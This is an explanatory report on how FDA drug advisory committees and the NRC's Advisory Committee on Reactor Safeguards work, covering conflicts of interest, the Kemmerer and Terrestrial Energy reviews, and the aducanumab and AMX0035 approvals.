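Most people who speak at the hearing favour the drug. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, examined 1,481 statements at 161 drug meetings from 2015 to 2023. According to the group's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, 82 per cent of speakers supported approval and 43 per cent disclosed a conflict of interest, typically money that they or their organisation had received from a drug manufacturer. Among patients who had taken the drug and their families, 99 per cent were in favour.

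An earlier study by Abola and Prasad found the same pattern at cancer meetings. They read the transcripts of 28 meetings from 2009 to 2014, which had 103 speakers (TechNewsLit). Only six gave a negative opinion (Medical Xpress, 2016). Prasad suggested that patients who have suffered serious side effects cannot travel to the meetings.

The FDA encourages speakers to disclose their financial ties but does not require it, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). In a study of 112 appearances before the committee on pain drugs, 22 speakers disclosed a conflict and the researchers found undisclosed conflicts for six, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

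Fierce Biotech reported that a senior FDA official repeated this criticism in early 2026, telling reporters that companies have strong incentives to choose the speakers. But a speaker funded by a sponsor may still have something useful to say. Abola and Prasad found that almost a third of the speakers in their study had taken the drug under discussion, and they thought patients offered a perspective the experts could not.

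It is harder to show that the speakers affect the result. The Mass General Brigham study was not designed to measure this, and Zhang and colleagues found no link between what speakers said and whether the FDA departed from the committee's advice. But that test would miss cases where a moving story persuaded both the committee and the agency.

Critics of a drug do attend. In the Mass General Brigham study, 72 per cent of statements by public health advocates who did not represent a particular disease opposed approval. They made up only 13 per cent of the total, so committee members would be misled if they judged public opinion by the number of speakers, but less so if they listened for new arguments.

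### Conflicts of interest among the members

Federal law generally bars committee members from a meeting that could affect their own financial interests. Members report their interests to the FDA beforehand, and the agency can exclude them or decide that it needs their expertise enough to make an exception. It uses two kinds of exception:

- a **waiver**, for a member with a financial conflict. The FDA must publish the nature and size of the interest at least 15 days before the meeting, along with its reasons.
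- an **appearance authorisation**, for a member whose relationships might make people doubt their impartiality. The FDA does not publish these. Officials told GAO that government ethics rules generally prohibit it.

GAO found that the FDA granted one waiver for the 17 meetings that two committees that review opioids held between June 2018 and May 2025. The agency invited an average of 29 members to each meeting, excluded members 15 times and authorised members with appearance issues seven times. These recent figures do not support the complaint by the official quoted by Fierce Biotech that the FDA had historically granted many waivers. GAO found similar results at other FDA committees.

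Outsiders cannot easily check how the FDA makes these decisions. Congress required the agency to issue guidance on financial conflicts, but that guidance was more than 13 years overdue when GAO reported in March 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, accepted GAO's recommendation to set a date for issuing it.

Patient and consumer representatives raise a different problem, because their ties to industry are often indirect, through the charities they work with. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of them, at least one such representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review, and the connection was often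 not disclosed at the meeting.

Kanter and Mankowitz pointed out that a single vote can matter when a committee is closely divided, but they did not test whether these ties changed any votes. Zhang and colleagues found that members' conflicts did not predict whether the FDA disagreed with a committee. As with the speakers, this does not show whether the conflicts affected the committee's own vote.

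Public Citizen wants the FDA to stop granting waivers to voting members, with rare exceptions. Defenders of waivers usually reply that the people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that treat it. GAO found few waivers on the opioid committees, so those committees at least could probably do without them. Banning every indirect tie would be harder, since earlier research cited by Kanter and Mankowitz found that about two-thirds of patient groups take industry money.

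### Unprepared members and leading questions

The same FDA official said that some members do not read the papers in advance and ask questions that show they have not understood the issue. He gave no figures in the remarks Fierce Biotech reported. Members receive the papers weeks before the meeting, so if he is right, the fault lies with the members or with the FDA's choice of them.

The agency has sometimes made the problem worse. In May 2025 the cancer drugs committee met to discuss four applications without temporary members who specialised in the diseases concerned. An FDA insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had stopped the agency from recruiting them and called the result "absolute chaos".

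The FDA writes the questions, which gives it another way to affect the outcome. Its guidance advises against leading questions and double negatives, and recommends including the questions in the briefing materials where possible so that members can prepare. If the chair thinks the FDA has left out an important question, the committee may vote on that too, if officials agree that it fits the announced topic.

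On 30 April the committee voted on whether the camizestrant trial showed a clinically meaningful benefit. For Truqap, according to AstraZeneca, the question was whether the benefits outweighed the risks. A member who voted no on camizestrant had not necessarily ruled out accelerated approval.

The FDA sometimes asks its advisers about timing. It asked them whether to delay a decision on the blood cancer drug selinexor until the results of another trial were available. They voted 8 to 5 for delay, which Brennan reported as a vote against accelerated approval. The FDA approved the drug before the results arrived.

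Daval and colleagues found that the wording of questions about approval varied substantially and might have affected the votes, but they did not measure the effect. A researcher could measure it by giving similar panels the same evidence and differently worded questions.

A vote also doesn't show how hesitant the members were, as Audrey Zhang told Brennan when discussing her own study. Public Citizen still wants the FDA to keep holding votes, and perhaps to hold more. A vote produces a public result that the agency has to explain, whereas after a long discussion with no vote, an agency that wanted to approve a drug could cite only the encouraging remarks.

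### Who appoints the members

The FDA usually invites nominations in the Federal Register and then chooses among the nominees. According to GAO, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the Assistant Secretary for Health and the FDA Commissioner may also appoint members directly, and the Secretary or the Commissioner may remove them. The officials a committee advises can therefore choose its members.

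This power matters most when a cabinet secretary has a known preference. In July 2026 a committee considered whether pharmacies that make up medicines for individual patients should be allowed to use four peptides (short chains of amino acids) again. The uses under consideration included healing wounds and losing weight. The FDA had restricted the peptides three years earlier because of safety concerns, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, had embraced them.

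Narrow majorities voted in favour of all four. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called this a victory for Kennedy's agenda and noted that nobody had rigorously tested the peptides for these uses. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the choice of members decided the result. But a few different appointments could reverse such a narrow majority, so a critic needs to know who chose the members as well as how they voted.

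### Whether the FDA has to reply

The FDA says in its voting guidance that it "seriously considers" a committee's recommendations, but the guidance does not require it to reply to the committee in writing. According to MacGregor and colleagues, the agency must publish its review file for a new drug 30 days after approval. That file may show why officials rejected the committee's advice.

MacGregor and colleagues worried that even this record might become less useful. The FDA had begun to publish a single combined review in place of separate ones by its medical reviewers, statisticians and other specialists. Committee members might no longer be able to tell whether any of the staff had shared their objections.

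## How the ACRS examines a reactor and writes its letter

The ACRS advises the NRC by letter. Members study a reactor, often for months, agree on their conclusions and reasons, and send them to the NRC, which publishes the letter. The committee's three officers described this work to the commissioners on 5 June 2026. The transcript, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (NRC, 2026), also covers recent changes in how the committee works and some of its difficulties with applicants.

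### The duty to report

Congress gave the committee its legal duties in 1957, when it amended the Atomic Energy Act. According to a letter by the ACRS (2026) on lessons from its recent reviews, people did not yet fully understand nuclear technology, and Congress wanted an extra layer of oversight. It gave the committee a broad mandate so that experts could use their experience to find dangers the regulations might not cover. The committee first advised the Atomic Energy Commission, and has advised the NRC since a reorganisation under a 1974 act.

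Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act set out the committee's duties today. Under section 29, it advises the commissioners on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. According to the NRC, the commissioners may also give it other work. Section 182b requires the committee to report publicly on each power reactor application. The section makes an exception for classified information, but the exception does not mention trade secrets.

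### From application to letter

Until recently, the committee went through an application chapter by chapter after NRC staff had finished their evaluation, so its review came late and added to the time a company waited for a licence. Commissioner Douglas Weaver, who has worked for the NRC staff and in industry, recalled that people saw it as running the gauntlet. The committee now starts soon after the staff accept an application, and works in parallel with them:

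1. One member lists the features that are unique, novel or noteworthy, which Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the committee to focus on. The other members challenge the list.
2. The committee meets the staff briefly and in private, to check that they have noticed the same issues.
3. The committee and the applicant plan a series of fact-finding meetings. Members send their main questions in advance.
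4. At the first of these meetings, the applicant describes the plant and presents its safety case. Later meetings cover the safety functions and the new features in more detail.
5. At a final meeting with the applicant, members check that they understand the safety case and that nobody has left a technical issue unresolved.
6. The committee meets the staff to discuss their safety evaluation report, once the report has no open items and is available for public discussion.
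7. Members write the letter.

Starting early gives the applicant and the staff time to deal with a serious problem before the NRC decides. The committee sends its questions ahead so that people can come prepared with the information it wants. One or two meetings may be enough for a familiar technology.

Some of this saving makes the review less open. Gregory Halnon, the committee's chairman, told the commissioners that members now settle some questions in a one-hour telephone call or a short conversation between experts instead of a formal subcommittee meeting. He also said that much of the committee's value never appears in the letter, because the staff or the applicant answers members' concerns before the committee writes it. Outsiders can read these exchanges in the transcript if they happen in a public meeting. They may never learn of a concern raised by telephone, and they cannot judge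 whether the answer was good.

Vice chairman David Petti compared writing the letter to messy sausage making, but said members reach a consensus this way because they have to talk through each issue. The committee wants readers to be able to follow the letter without opening the application. Petti said members sometimes have to piece the safety case together themselves because it is hard to find in a 1,000-page safety analysis report.

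The committee's bylaws allow a member to attach additional comments to a letter. The letter identifies these as the member's personal views, which the committee has not adopted. A member can use the comments to disagree publicly with the letter or to support it. Robert Martin, for example, endorsed the March 2026 letter on lessons learned but criticized how some applicants treat very unlikely accidents. They include such accidents in their risk calculations and then drop any that fall below a fixed frequency. Martin thought they should normally exclude an accident earlier, when they list the plant's hazards, and explain why.

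The committee can ask the staff for a written reply, but often doesn't. The ACRS list of its 2025 letters includes eight dated between 22 February and 22 September, and gives a staff reply date for only two.

### Reviewing the whole plant

NRC staff check each chapter of an application against the regulations and the agency's guidance. The committee starts from what a reactor must do to stay safe:

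- control the heat it generates, mainly by controlling the nuclear chain reaction
- remove heat, including the heat that the fuel still gives off after the reactor shuts down
- retain its radioactive material.

It also looks for defence in depth, which means further layers of protection in case one fails. Members work down from these functions to the systems that perform them. They also work up from anything new in the design, such as an unfamiliar fuel, coolant or valve, to see how it affects the safety case. Craig Harrington, the third officer, said that members consider the whole safety case but examine only the new parts in depth. They ask what an established part does in the plant, but do not usually question whether it works.

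Petti gave two examples of how this differs from checking compliance. A long-established vendor had compared its computer model with 100 or 200 test cases, and the results all agreed within 2 per cent. A developer of an advanced reactor had only three or four suitable experiments. A reviewer with a checklist might tell the developer that this was not enough. Petti would first ask how much harm an error in the model could cause, because a large safety margin might make the error unimportant.

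Another developer had measurements from four or five older reactors, but they did not match the scale of its own design. Following the NRC's guidance strictly might have required it to build a million-dollar test facility. Petti wanted to see how well the developer's model predicted the existing measurements, particularly since nobody doubts that sodium can carry heat away.

In both cases the committee was willing to accept less than the guidance seemed to require, but it is more demanding about computer models. Petti complained that some developers trust them too much, and the committee wants developers to confirm the important results by experiment.

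Relying on judgement has its own risks. Halnon accepted that the committee may miss smaller failures to comply with the rules, which is one reason the NRC needs both reviews. Harrington added that less prescriptive rules make it harder to treat applicants equally. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a company has met a numerical limit, but has to know much more to dispute an expert's view that a margin is large enough.

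### The Kemmerer letter

The committee's review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming shows how the process works. The first three dates come from ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025), and most of the others come from NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026), in which the commissioners gave their decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–9 and 21–23 October 2025 | A subcommittee meets TerraPower and NRC staff |
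| 5–6 November 2025 | The full committee completes its review |
| 16 November 2025 | The committee sends its letter |
| By 3 December 2025 | The NRC announces that staff have finished their final evaluation |
| 12 January 2026 | The commissioners send nine written questions to the staff and the company |
| 21 and 26 January 2026 | The company and the staff answer |
| 4 March 2026 | The commissioners authorise the permit |
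| 9 March 2026 | Staff issue the permit |

The December date comes from Nuclear News' *NRC completes safety review for TerraPower's Kemmerer project* (2025), and the permit date comes from the NRC. Staff sent the committee draft chapters for the November meeting, before the evaluation was final, and warned that the chapters could still change, according to an email in the ACRS file. They also marked three of the chapters as non-public.

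The committee supported the permit. It agreed with the staff that TerraPower could build the plant in line with the regulations, and it accepted the company's method of using estimates of risk to decide which parts of the plant matter most for safety. No earlier application for a power reactor had used that method. But the committee also listed the subjects that would need special attention before the plant could operate. The main ones were:

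| Subject | TerraPower's plan | What the committee expects in the operating licence application |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents | To leave out an accident that designers of earlier sodium reactors considered, in which fuel shifts and the chain reaction speeds up | Evidence that such an accident is not credible |
| Control rods | To prevent the withdrawal of more than one rod with a device that it does not class as safety equipment | The result of TerraPower's review of that classification |
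| Cooling | To let sodium and air circulate naturally and carry away heat | Proof that the flow is strong enough, and a reliable way to keep the air passages open |
| Containment | To use several barriers, with higher permitted leak rates than in earlier designs | Accident analyses that confirm the barriers are adequate |
| Sodium fires | To put two barriers between the sodium and the air in selected places | More detail on the barriers, on how a fire would spread and on how to fight it |
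| Heat exchanger between sodium and salt | To continue research on one of the least mature parts of the plant | Progress on materials, chemical reactions and the detection of leaks |

The committee also noted that the application did not discuss the uncertainties in some of the most complex calculations, or how much margin they left.

The committee could support the permit with so many questions open because a company may apply for a construction permit with only a preliminary design. It reasoned that TerraPower had improved on earlier sodium reactors. The company's plant has two different ways to shut down and two systems for removing heat, and its metal fuel stores less energy than the oxide fuel in other designs. Members therefore thought it reasonable to expect that the company could prove its case later.

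A critic can still question the expectation, because if the tests go badly, TerraPower will have to change a plant it has already built, and the NRC will be under pressure to accept a small change instead of a large one. The committee did not discuss this pressure in its letter. In June 2026, however, Petti warned that many construction permit applications lack detailed analysis, which leaves more work for the operating licence review. He expected the first of these reviews to be more intense, and thought the NRC might need extra staff to complete them within its 18-month schedule.

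The commissioners treated the letter as an exhibit in their hearing. They asked whether the staff's review was sufficient and whether the staff had reasonably supported their findings, rather than examining the application afresh. They would not second-guess a technical finding unless the review was incomplete or the explanation inadequate. The committee is therefore more likely than the commissioners to find a technical mistake that the staff explained well.

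The order did repeat one of the committee's concerns. Citing both the staff and the committee, the commissioners described a reaction between sodium and salt in the heat exchanger as one of the greatest uncertainties about the plant's hazards. A proposed permit condition would require the company to report every year on its research into the heat exchanger. But the staff had identified the same problem, so they might have proposed the condition without the committee's letter.

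The committee did not ask for a reply to this letter, or to its June 2026 letter supporting a permit for a reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee. According to Halnon, staff keep their own record of what an applicant has promised for the operating licence. An outsider could follow the open questions at Kemmerer more easily if the staff had also written to the committee to say how they planned to deal with each one.

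### A company that kept its design criteria secret

Reactor developers often mark parts of their papers as proprietary to keep the information from competitors. Petti said most make enough public for an open discussion, but he described one review, of a company he did not name, in which everything was proprietary. Members had to go up to a screen to read the material, and could not discuss what they saw because the meeting was open to the public. He said the letter was one of the most difficult the committee had ever written.

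Petti's description closely matches the committee's review of Terrestrial Energy, which is developing a reactor that uses molten salt as its fuel. The company had withheld all of its principal design criteria, the basic requirements that a reactor's design must meet, which might include a reliable way to stop the chain reaction.

As Terrestrial's fuel gets hotter, the chain reaction slows down. The company wanted to rely on this effect to control the reactor after an accident, with no automatic system to shut it down. It would also have accepted a "safe state" in which the chain reaction continued. In its letter of 21 April 2025, *Terrestrial Energy's Principal Design Criteria for the Integral Molten Salt Reactor*, the ACRS replied that nobody had yet shown that this would work in Terrestrial's design. Experience with molten salt reactors comes mostly from a small experiment in the 1960s,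 which used a different salt. Terrestrial's reactor would be about 60 times as powerful.

The committee wanted an automatic protection system and a way to stop the chain reaction completely. It also wanted Terrestrial to publish the criteria, because the safety of the whole design depends on them. It asked the staff to respond before issuing their final evaluation.

NRC staff answered seven weeks later in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Response to the Advisory Committee* (2025) and stood by their draft. They pointed out that operators could still stop the chain reaction with a separate control system. The company would also have to prove its approach when it applied for a licence, through analysis, tests, experience or a prototype. The NRC had already allowed another developer, NuScale, to use a safe state of this kind.

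The staff agreed that companies do not usually withhold their design criteria. But Terrestrial had submitted its criteria in a topical report, a paper on a single subject that a company can send to the NRC before it applies for a licence. The staff said such a report may be proprietary, and that the criteria become public once they appear in an application's safety analysis report.

The two sides disagreed mainly about when to settle these questions. Staff were content to wait for an application. Petti argued in 2026 that the NRC should settle them at the start. Halnon's reason for doing so was that companies should choose their criteria and then design a plant to meet them, but some seemed to be changing the criteria to suit a design they already had. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, did not rule out that this might sometimes be appropriate for an innovative technology.

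Waiting is worse for outsiders than for the staff, who can read the criteria in the meantime. In its letter, the committee told the public which requirements it disputed, but the company may spend years designing a plant around the criteria before outsiders can read them in full. Terrestrial Energy says the NRC issued its evaluation of the criteria in September 2025.

In these letters, neither the committee nor the staff gave Terrestrial's reasons for secrecy. A company with a new kind of reactor might reasonably fear that its criteria would show competitors how the design works. That fear would not justify withholding requirements that came from a public source. In comments on one of Terrestrial's papers, NRC staff asked how criteria could be proprietary when the company had taken them from the agency's own guidance with slight changes or none.

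### Safety results outside the public file

An applicant can also keep information out of public view without claiming that it is secret. Some companies follow a newer outline for advanced reactor applications, which does not require them to include the full results of their accident analyses. They leave these results in supporting documents, which the NRC staff read during an audit. Only the staff's report on the audit then goes in the docket, the NRC's file of documents for each application.

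The committee wants the results in the application itself. An applicant may show that an accident would release less radiation than the limit allows, but Petti also wants to know how close the fuel or the structure would come to failing.

**Example – A reactor stays within its dose limit**

A company applies to build a reactor with a new coolant. According to its application, the worst accident it has analysed would give a person at the site fence a tenth of the permitted radiation dose. The company keeps the detailed results in a separate report, which NRC staff read during an audit.

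The report includes a graph of a steel vessel's temperature during the accident. The steel reaches 690 degrees, and it starts to lose its strength at 700. If the company's temperature estimate is 2 per cent too low, the vessel could fail and far more radioactive material could escape.

An engineer at a nearby university reads the application, sees that the dose is well below the limit and has no reason to object. If the company had included the graph, she could have asked how accurately its model predicts the temperature of the steel.

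Applicants that leave out their results can say that they followed the outline. Petti also thought that they were trying to put as little on the docket as possible. He did not say why, but a company still changing its design may not want to file details that it will soon have to correct. He noted that another applicant had included its results, and he thought the problem arose partly because the outline was new. Nieh was concerned because Part 53, a set of NRC licensing rules, relies heavily on the same outline, so more applicants may soon leave out their results.

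Sometimes the only public record of a safety feature is what somebody said at a meeting. The Clinch River reactor has three cooling units that remove heat after a shutdown, and a mechanical interlock is meant to stop anyone from isolating more than one of them. ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026) cites the interlock as one reason the loss of all three units is highly unlikely. The company had not described the interlock in its application, but told members about it at a subcommittee meeting in April 2026 and promised to include it in the final safety analysis report. The committee recorded this in a footnote, so a reader can find the discussion in the transcript and check later whether the company kept its promise.

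The Clinch River letter also lists the staff's December 2025 evaluation as non-public. Staff published their final evaluation in June 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026). Someone who attended the April meeting may therefore have been unable to read the version members were using.

A drug sponsor must persuade the FDA before withholding a summary of its safety data, but a reactor developer that leaves comparable results in a supporting document has no redaction to justify.

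### A letter compared with a vote

ACRS members had ten days after their November meeting to finish the Kemmerer letter. The letter gives a single set of reasons, which the staff, the company or a critic can answer point by point. To find out why an FDA committee opposed a drug, by contrast, a reader has to compare the remarks of perhaps a dozen people, who may have had different reasons.

A vote shows disagreement better than a consensus letter does. After the camizestrant vote, anyone could see that a third of the members disagreed with the result. A consensus letter may hide a similar division unless a member attaches comments. Members may also soften a criticism until all of them can accept it, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly some of them felt. The ACRS could show how its members divided by publishing a count for and against its main conclusion alongside the letter.

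Outsiders also had much longer to read the ACRS's advice than the FDA has to allow for its briefing documents. The commissioners authorised the Kemmerer permit 108 days after the committee signed its letter, whereas the FDA can post its documents as late as two business days before a vote. But the ACRS had finished reviewing the permit by the time its letter appeared, so a reader who found a mistake in the letter would have had to take the objection to the staff or the commissioners.

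The committee will review the same plant again when TerraPower applies for an operating licence, whereas FDA committees rarely review a drug twice. Halnon said that members will begin an operating licence review by rereading their letter on the construction permit, so they now put the most important issues in the main text. Several members may have left by then, but their successors will have a list of what the company still had to prove. Anyone outside the NRC who wants to ask for the test results will have the same list.

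## What early publication exposed, and whether decisions changed

The same FDA advisory committee reviewed aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, in 2020 and AMX0035, Amylyx's treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), in 2022. The FDA approved both drugs despite its staff's objections to the companies' evidence, which the public could read before the agency decided. No committee member voted in favor of aducanumab on the main question, while AMX0035 lost one committee vote and won another.

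### Two identical trials with different results

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears deposits of the protein amyloid beta from the brain. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302, to test whether this slows Alzheimer's disease. It stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis of about half the patients suggested that neither would succeed.

That analysis used results up to December 2018. After Biogen added the next three months of results, Study 302 looked like a success and Study 301 still looked like a failure. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point dementia scale than those on a placebo. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

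The FDA's neurologists and statisticians disagreed about how to explain this. *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a report by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce, includes minutes of a 2021 internal FDA discussion that record both positions. The neurologists thought Study 301 did not contradict Study 302. Biogen had raised the dose for some patients partway through the trials, and patients in Study 301 had received less of the drug than those in Study 302. Study 301's high-dose group also included more people whose disease progressed unusually fast.

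The statisticians replied that Study 301 still failed even without three of its four fastest-declining patients. They also found that, after the dose change, the low dose in Study 302 had done better than the high dose, which counts against the claim that Study 301 failed because of low doses. The neurologists had looked for their explanations after seeing the results, and a determined search through a failed trial will often turn up some explanation.

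### A briefing document with two authors

From July 2019, FDA and Biogen staff analysed the trials together. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the staff of the same House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. They could not establish the full number because the FDA had not kept complete records.

The FDA's statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019 their reviewer, Tristan Massie, told a meeting of colleagues from his own office that the evidence did not meet the legal standard for approval. The neurologists reviewing the drug did not attend. By October the neurologists had told Biogen that the evidence pointed towards full approval, and they stopped inviting the statisticians to the group.

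For aducanumab, FDA staff and Biogen wrote a single briefing document instead of the usual two, and each had its own sections. The FDA's cancer office had introduced this format in 2019 to avoid repeating facts, and its advisers liked it. According to the House committees, the agency had used it nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen described the document as the neurology division's first in this format.

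The statisticians learned of the plan when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due. They wanted the document to include a separate statistical review. The review appeared as the last appendix, starting on page 246 of more than 300, and the table of contents listed it only as "Appendix 2".

Biogen could read the FDA's draft responses while it was still writing its own sections. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked the company to move a paragraph that the FDA had written for its own response into Biogen's part of the document. Readers of the final version would therefore take the agency's words for Biogen's.

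**Example – One official writes both opinions**

A company tests a new knee implant at two hospitals. Patients recover faster with it at the first hospital but not at the second. The company and the regulator write a joint paper for an advisory committee.

An official at the regulator drafts a sentence saying the second hospital's results do not count against the implant because its surgeons lacked experience. She decides the sentence fits better in the company's section and moves it there. In the regulator's section, she writes that the agency agrees with the company about the surgeons.

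Only one person reached the conclusion, but a committee member who reads it in both sections is reassured, thinking that two organisations did. If the company had written its own paper, it might never have mentioned the surgeons, and the official would have had to defend the idea as her own.

The FDA's internal review, completed in May 2021, concluded that a joint document was not appropriate for aducanumab and recommended the format only when FDA staff agree about the data. This would keep a dissenting review out of the appendices, but it would not solve the problem in the example. Outsiders have more reason to ask whether the regulator and the company reached their views separately when the two agree, and a joint text makes that hard to find out.

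### The vote on aducanumab

The FDA released the document on 4 November 2020, two days before the committee met. Biogen's shares rose 44 per cent, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*. Investors took the document as a sign that the FDA would approve aducanumab, which it later did.

Anyone who found a mistake in the document was too late to write to the committee about it. Alzforum (2020), a news site on Alzheimer's research, reported that the FDA would forward comments to the members only if they arrived by 23 October, 12 days before it released the papers. The agency itself would consider comments until 5 November. Outsiders could also speak at the meeting. Zuckerman (2020) did so in *NCHR Statement at FDA Alzheimer's Advisory Committee Meeting On Aducanumab*, on behalf of a research centre that takes no money from the makers of medical products.

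The committee voted on four questions. Oakes (2020), in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, recorded the results:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, considered without Study 301, strongly support the drug's effectiveness? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, support it? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
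| Taking all three studies into account, can Study 302 serve as the main evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members objected to the first question's instruction to ignore the failed trial. Michael Gold, the nonvoting industry representative, could not see how anyone could separate two studies with the same design. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician, called the FDA's presentation "terrifically one-sided" and complained that its statistician had not had the chance to present his own analysis.

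Massie's review still reached the committee. Pink Sheet's *Flaws Of Virtual Advisory Committees Highlighted At Aducanumab Panel* notes that the FDA had released both the clinical and the statistical views before the meeting, and that at least three members thanked Massie by name. Another member, Caleb Alexander, compared the two FDA reviews to a television with the sound and picture out of sync, according to PBS's *FDA panel urges rejection of experimental Alzheimer's drug*.

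Publication let people outside the committee see that the FDA's own experts disagreed, and judge the committee's vote against what both sides had written. Committee members would have seen the statistical review without publication.

### Approval on grounds the committee had not discussed

The FDA took another seven months to decide. Most of the dates below come from the House committees' report.

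| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 November 2020 | The committee votes |
| 9 December 2020 | Public Citizen asks for an investigation of the FDA's work with Biogen |
| 7 April 2021 | An internal FDA council finishes its discussion; most members think the evidence falls short of full approval |
| 26 April 2021 | Senior officials back accelerated approval; the head of the statistics office dissents |
| 28 April 2021 | The FDA tells Biogen that it is considering accelerated approval |
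| 7 June 2021 | The FDA grants accelerated approval. **The public first learns of the change** |

Some committee members continued to oppose approval after the vote. Alexander and colleagues argued in an editorial that no persuasive evidence supported it, and other members told Alzforum that they agreed (*Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*). These members were responding to the case for full approval, the only one they had seen.

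Accelerated approval lets the FDA rely on a surrogate, a measurable effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, the surrogate was the removal of amyloid. At the November meeting, Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. The FDA's 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's disease also stated that there was not enough reliable evidence to do so.

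The FDA told the House committees that it had relied on results from aducanumab and two other drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab. Some of those results were not available in November. This is a respectable reason for changing its mind, but the FDA did not ask the advisory committee or its own internal council about the new argument. According to the council's minutes, one senior official suggested accelerated approval and nobody discussed it further.

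The argument had an obvious weak point for the committee to examine. The statisticians had told the council that, in Study 302, changes in a patient's amyloid had little or no connection with changes in the patient's condition. The FDA's pharmacologists replied that comparing individual patients can mislead even when the link across groups is strong. Emerson and his colleagues were well qualified to judge this dispute.

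Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, a two-page memorandum to the committee's chair, acknowledged the vote and the conflict between the trials and explained why the FDA thought removing amyloid was enough. The FDA's rules do not guarantee a reasoned reply, but this one was dated 7 June, the day of the approval. The agency's review files contained longer answers to the panel, according to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, and those also came out after the decision.

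The case for full approval met most of the five conditions for a decision to be open to challenge, though readers had only two days with it. The case for accelerated approval met none, and Biogen knew about it 40 days before the public did. The FDA similarly relied on analyses of camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, that AstraZeneca supplied after the committee had voted. Early publication cannot prevent a decision from resting on an unexamined argument if the agency can adopt a new one afterwards. To close this gap, the FDA would have to publish the new argument and accept comments on it, even if it did not hold a second meeting.

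### What critics did change

Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

Critics won one change within a month. The FDA had approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. After doctors objected, Biogen asked for a narrower label, and in July 2021 the FDA agreed. So an objection can succeed after a decision, at least when the company has a reason to accept it. Biogen's staff had warned in 2020 that promoting the drug beyond the trial population could damage the company's credibility. The FDA would probably have heard the same objection sooner if it had asked the committee about the label.

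Several large medical centres, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to adopt aducanumab. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had once estimated that the drug might earn as much as $18 billion a year, but it earned $3 million in 2021. The initial price of $56,000 a year and the risk of side effects would have put off some buyers in any case. But the public record of the meeting also gave buyers a detailed account of what was wrong with the evidence, from experts who had no part in selling the drug.

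Publication also exposed how the FDA had worked with Biogen. Public Citizen (2020) used the joint document and Biogen's press releases and presentations as evidence that the agency had compromised its independence. Public Citizen's complaints led to the FDA's internal review. The reviewers found nothing improper in the early collaboration, given the need for a treatment, but they criticised the joint document and the late handling of the statisticians' dissent.

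The FDA's own reviewers finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval, but their findings stayed inside the agency until the House committees published them in December 2022. A critic arguing in June 2021 that the committee had received an unbalanced document would not have known that these reviewers agreed.

### Two votes on AMX0035

ALS kills the nerve cells that control the muscles, and most patients die within a few years. Amylyx applied for approval of AMX0035 to treat ALS based on one mid-stage trial and an extension in which patients who had received a placebo could switch to the drug. Freilich and Massie (2022), in *AMX0035 Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee*, told the committee that the usual standard for approval is two sound studies, one study with confirmatory evidence, or a single large, exceptionally persuasive study.

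The committee first met on 30 March 2022, again with a combined briefing document from the FDA (2022) and the company. Ten months earlier, the internal review had advised against this format when staff disagree. Six of the ten members voted that the evidence was not enough.

Canada then approved the drug, and in July the FDA announced that the committee would meet again (Meglio, *FDA Advisory Committee Agrees to Reconvene for Decision on ALS Treatment AMX0035*, 2022). Amylyx had submitted new analyses of how long its patients survived. The FDA and Amylyx wrote separate papers for the second meeting (*AMX0035 for the Treatment of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, 2022).

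This time it was clear which opinions were the FDA staff's and which were the company's. BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Backs Amylyx ALS Drug in Rare Second Vote* reports that the staff called the analysis "simply a new method for analyzing the same survival data". Their main objection concerned the patients who had switched from the placebo to AMX0035. To estimate how long those patients would have lived without the drug, an analyst has to assume how much it helped them. Amylyx assumed that the benefit grew in proportion to the time on the drug, and the staff said nobody could test this.

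The FDA posted the papers on Friday 2 September for a meeting on Wednesday 7 September. Readers had the rest of Friday, a three-day holiday weekend and Tuesday to check the staff's reasoning.

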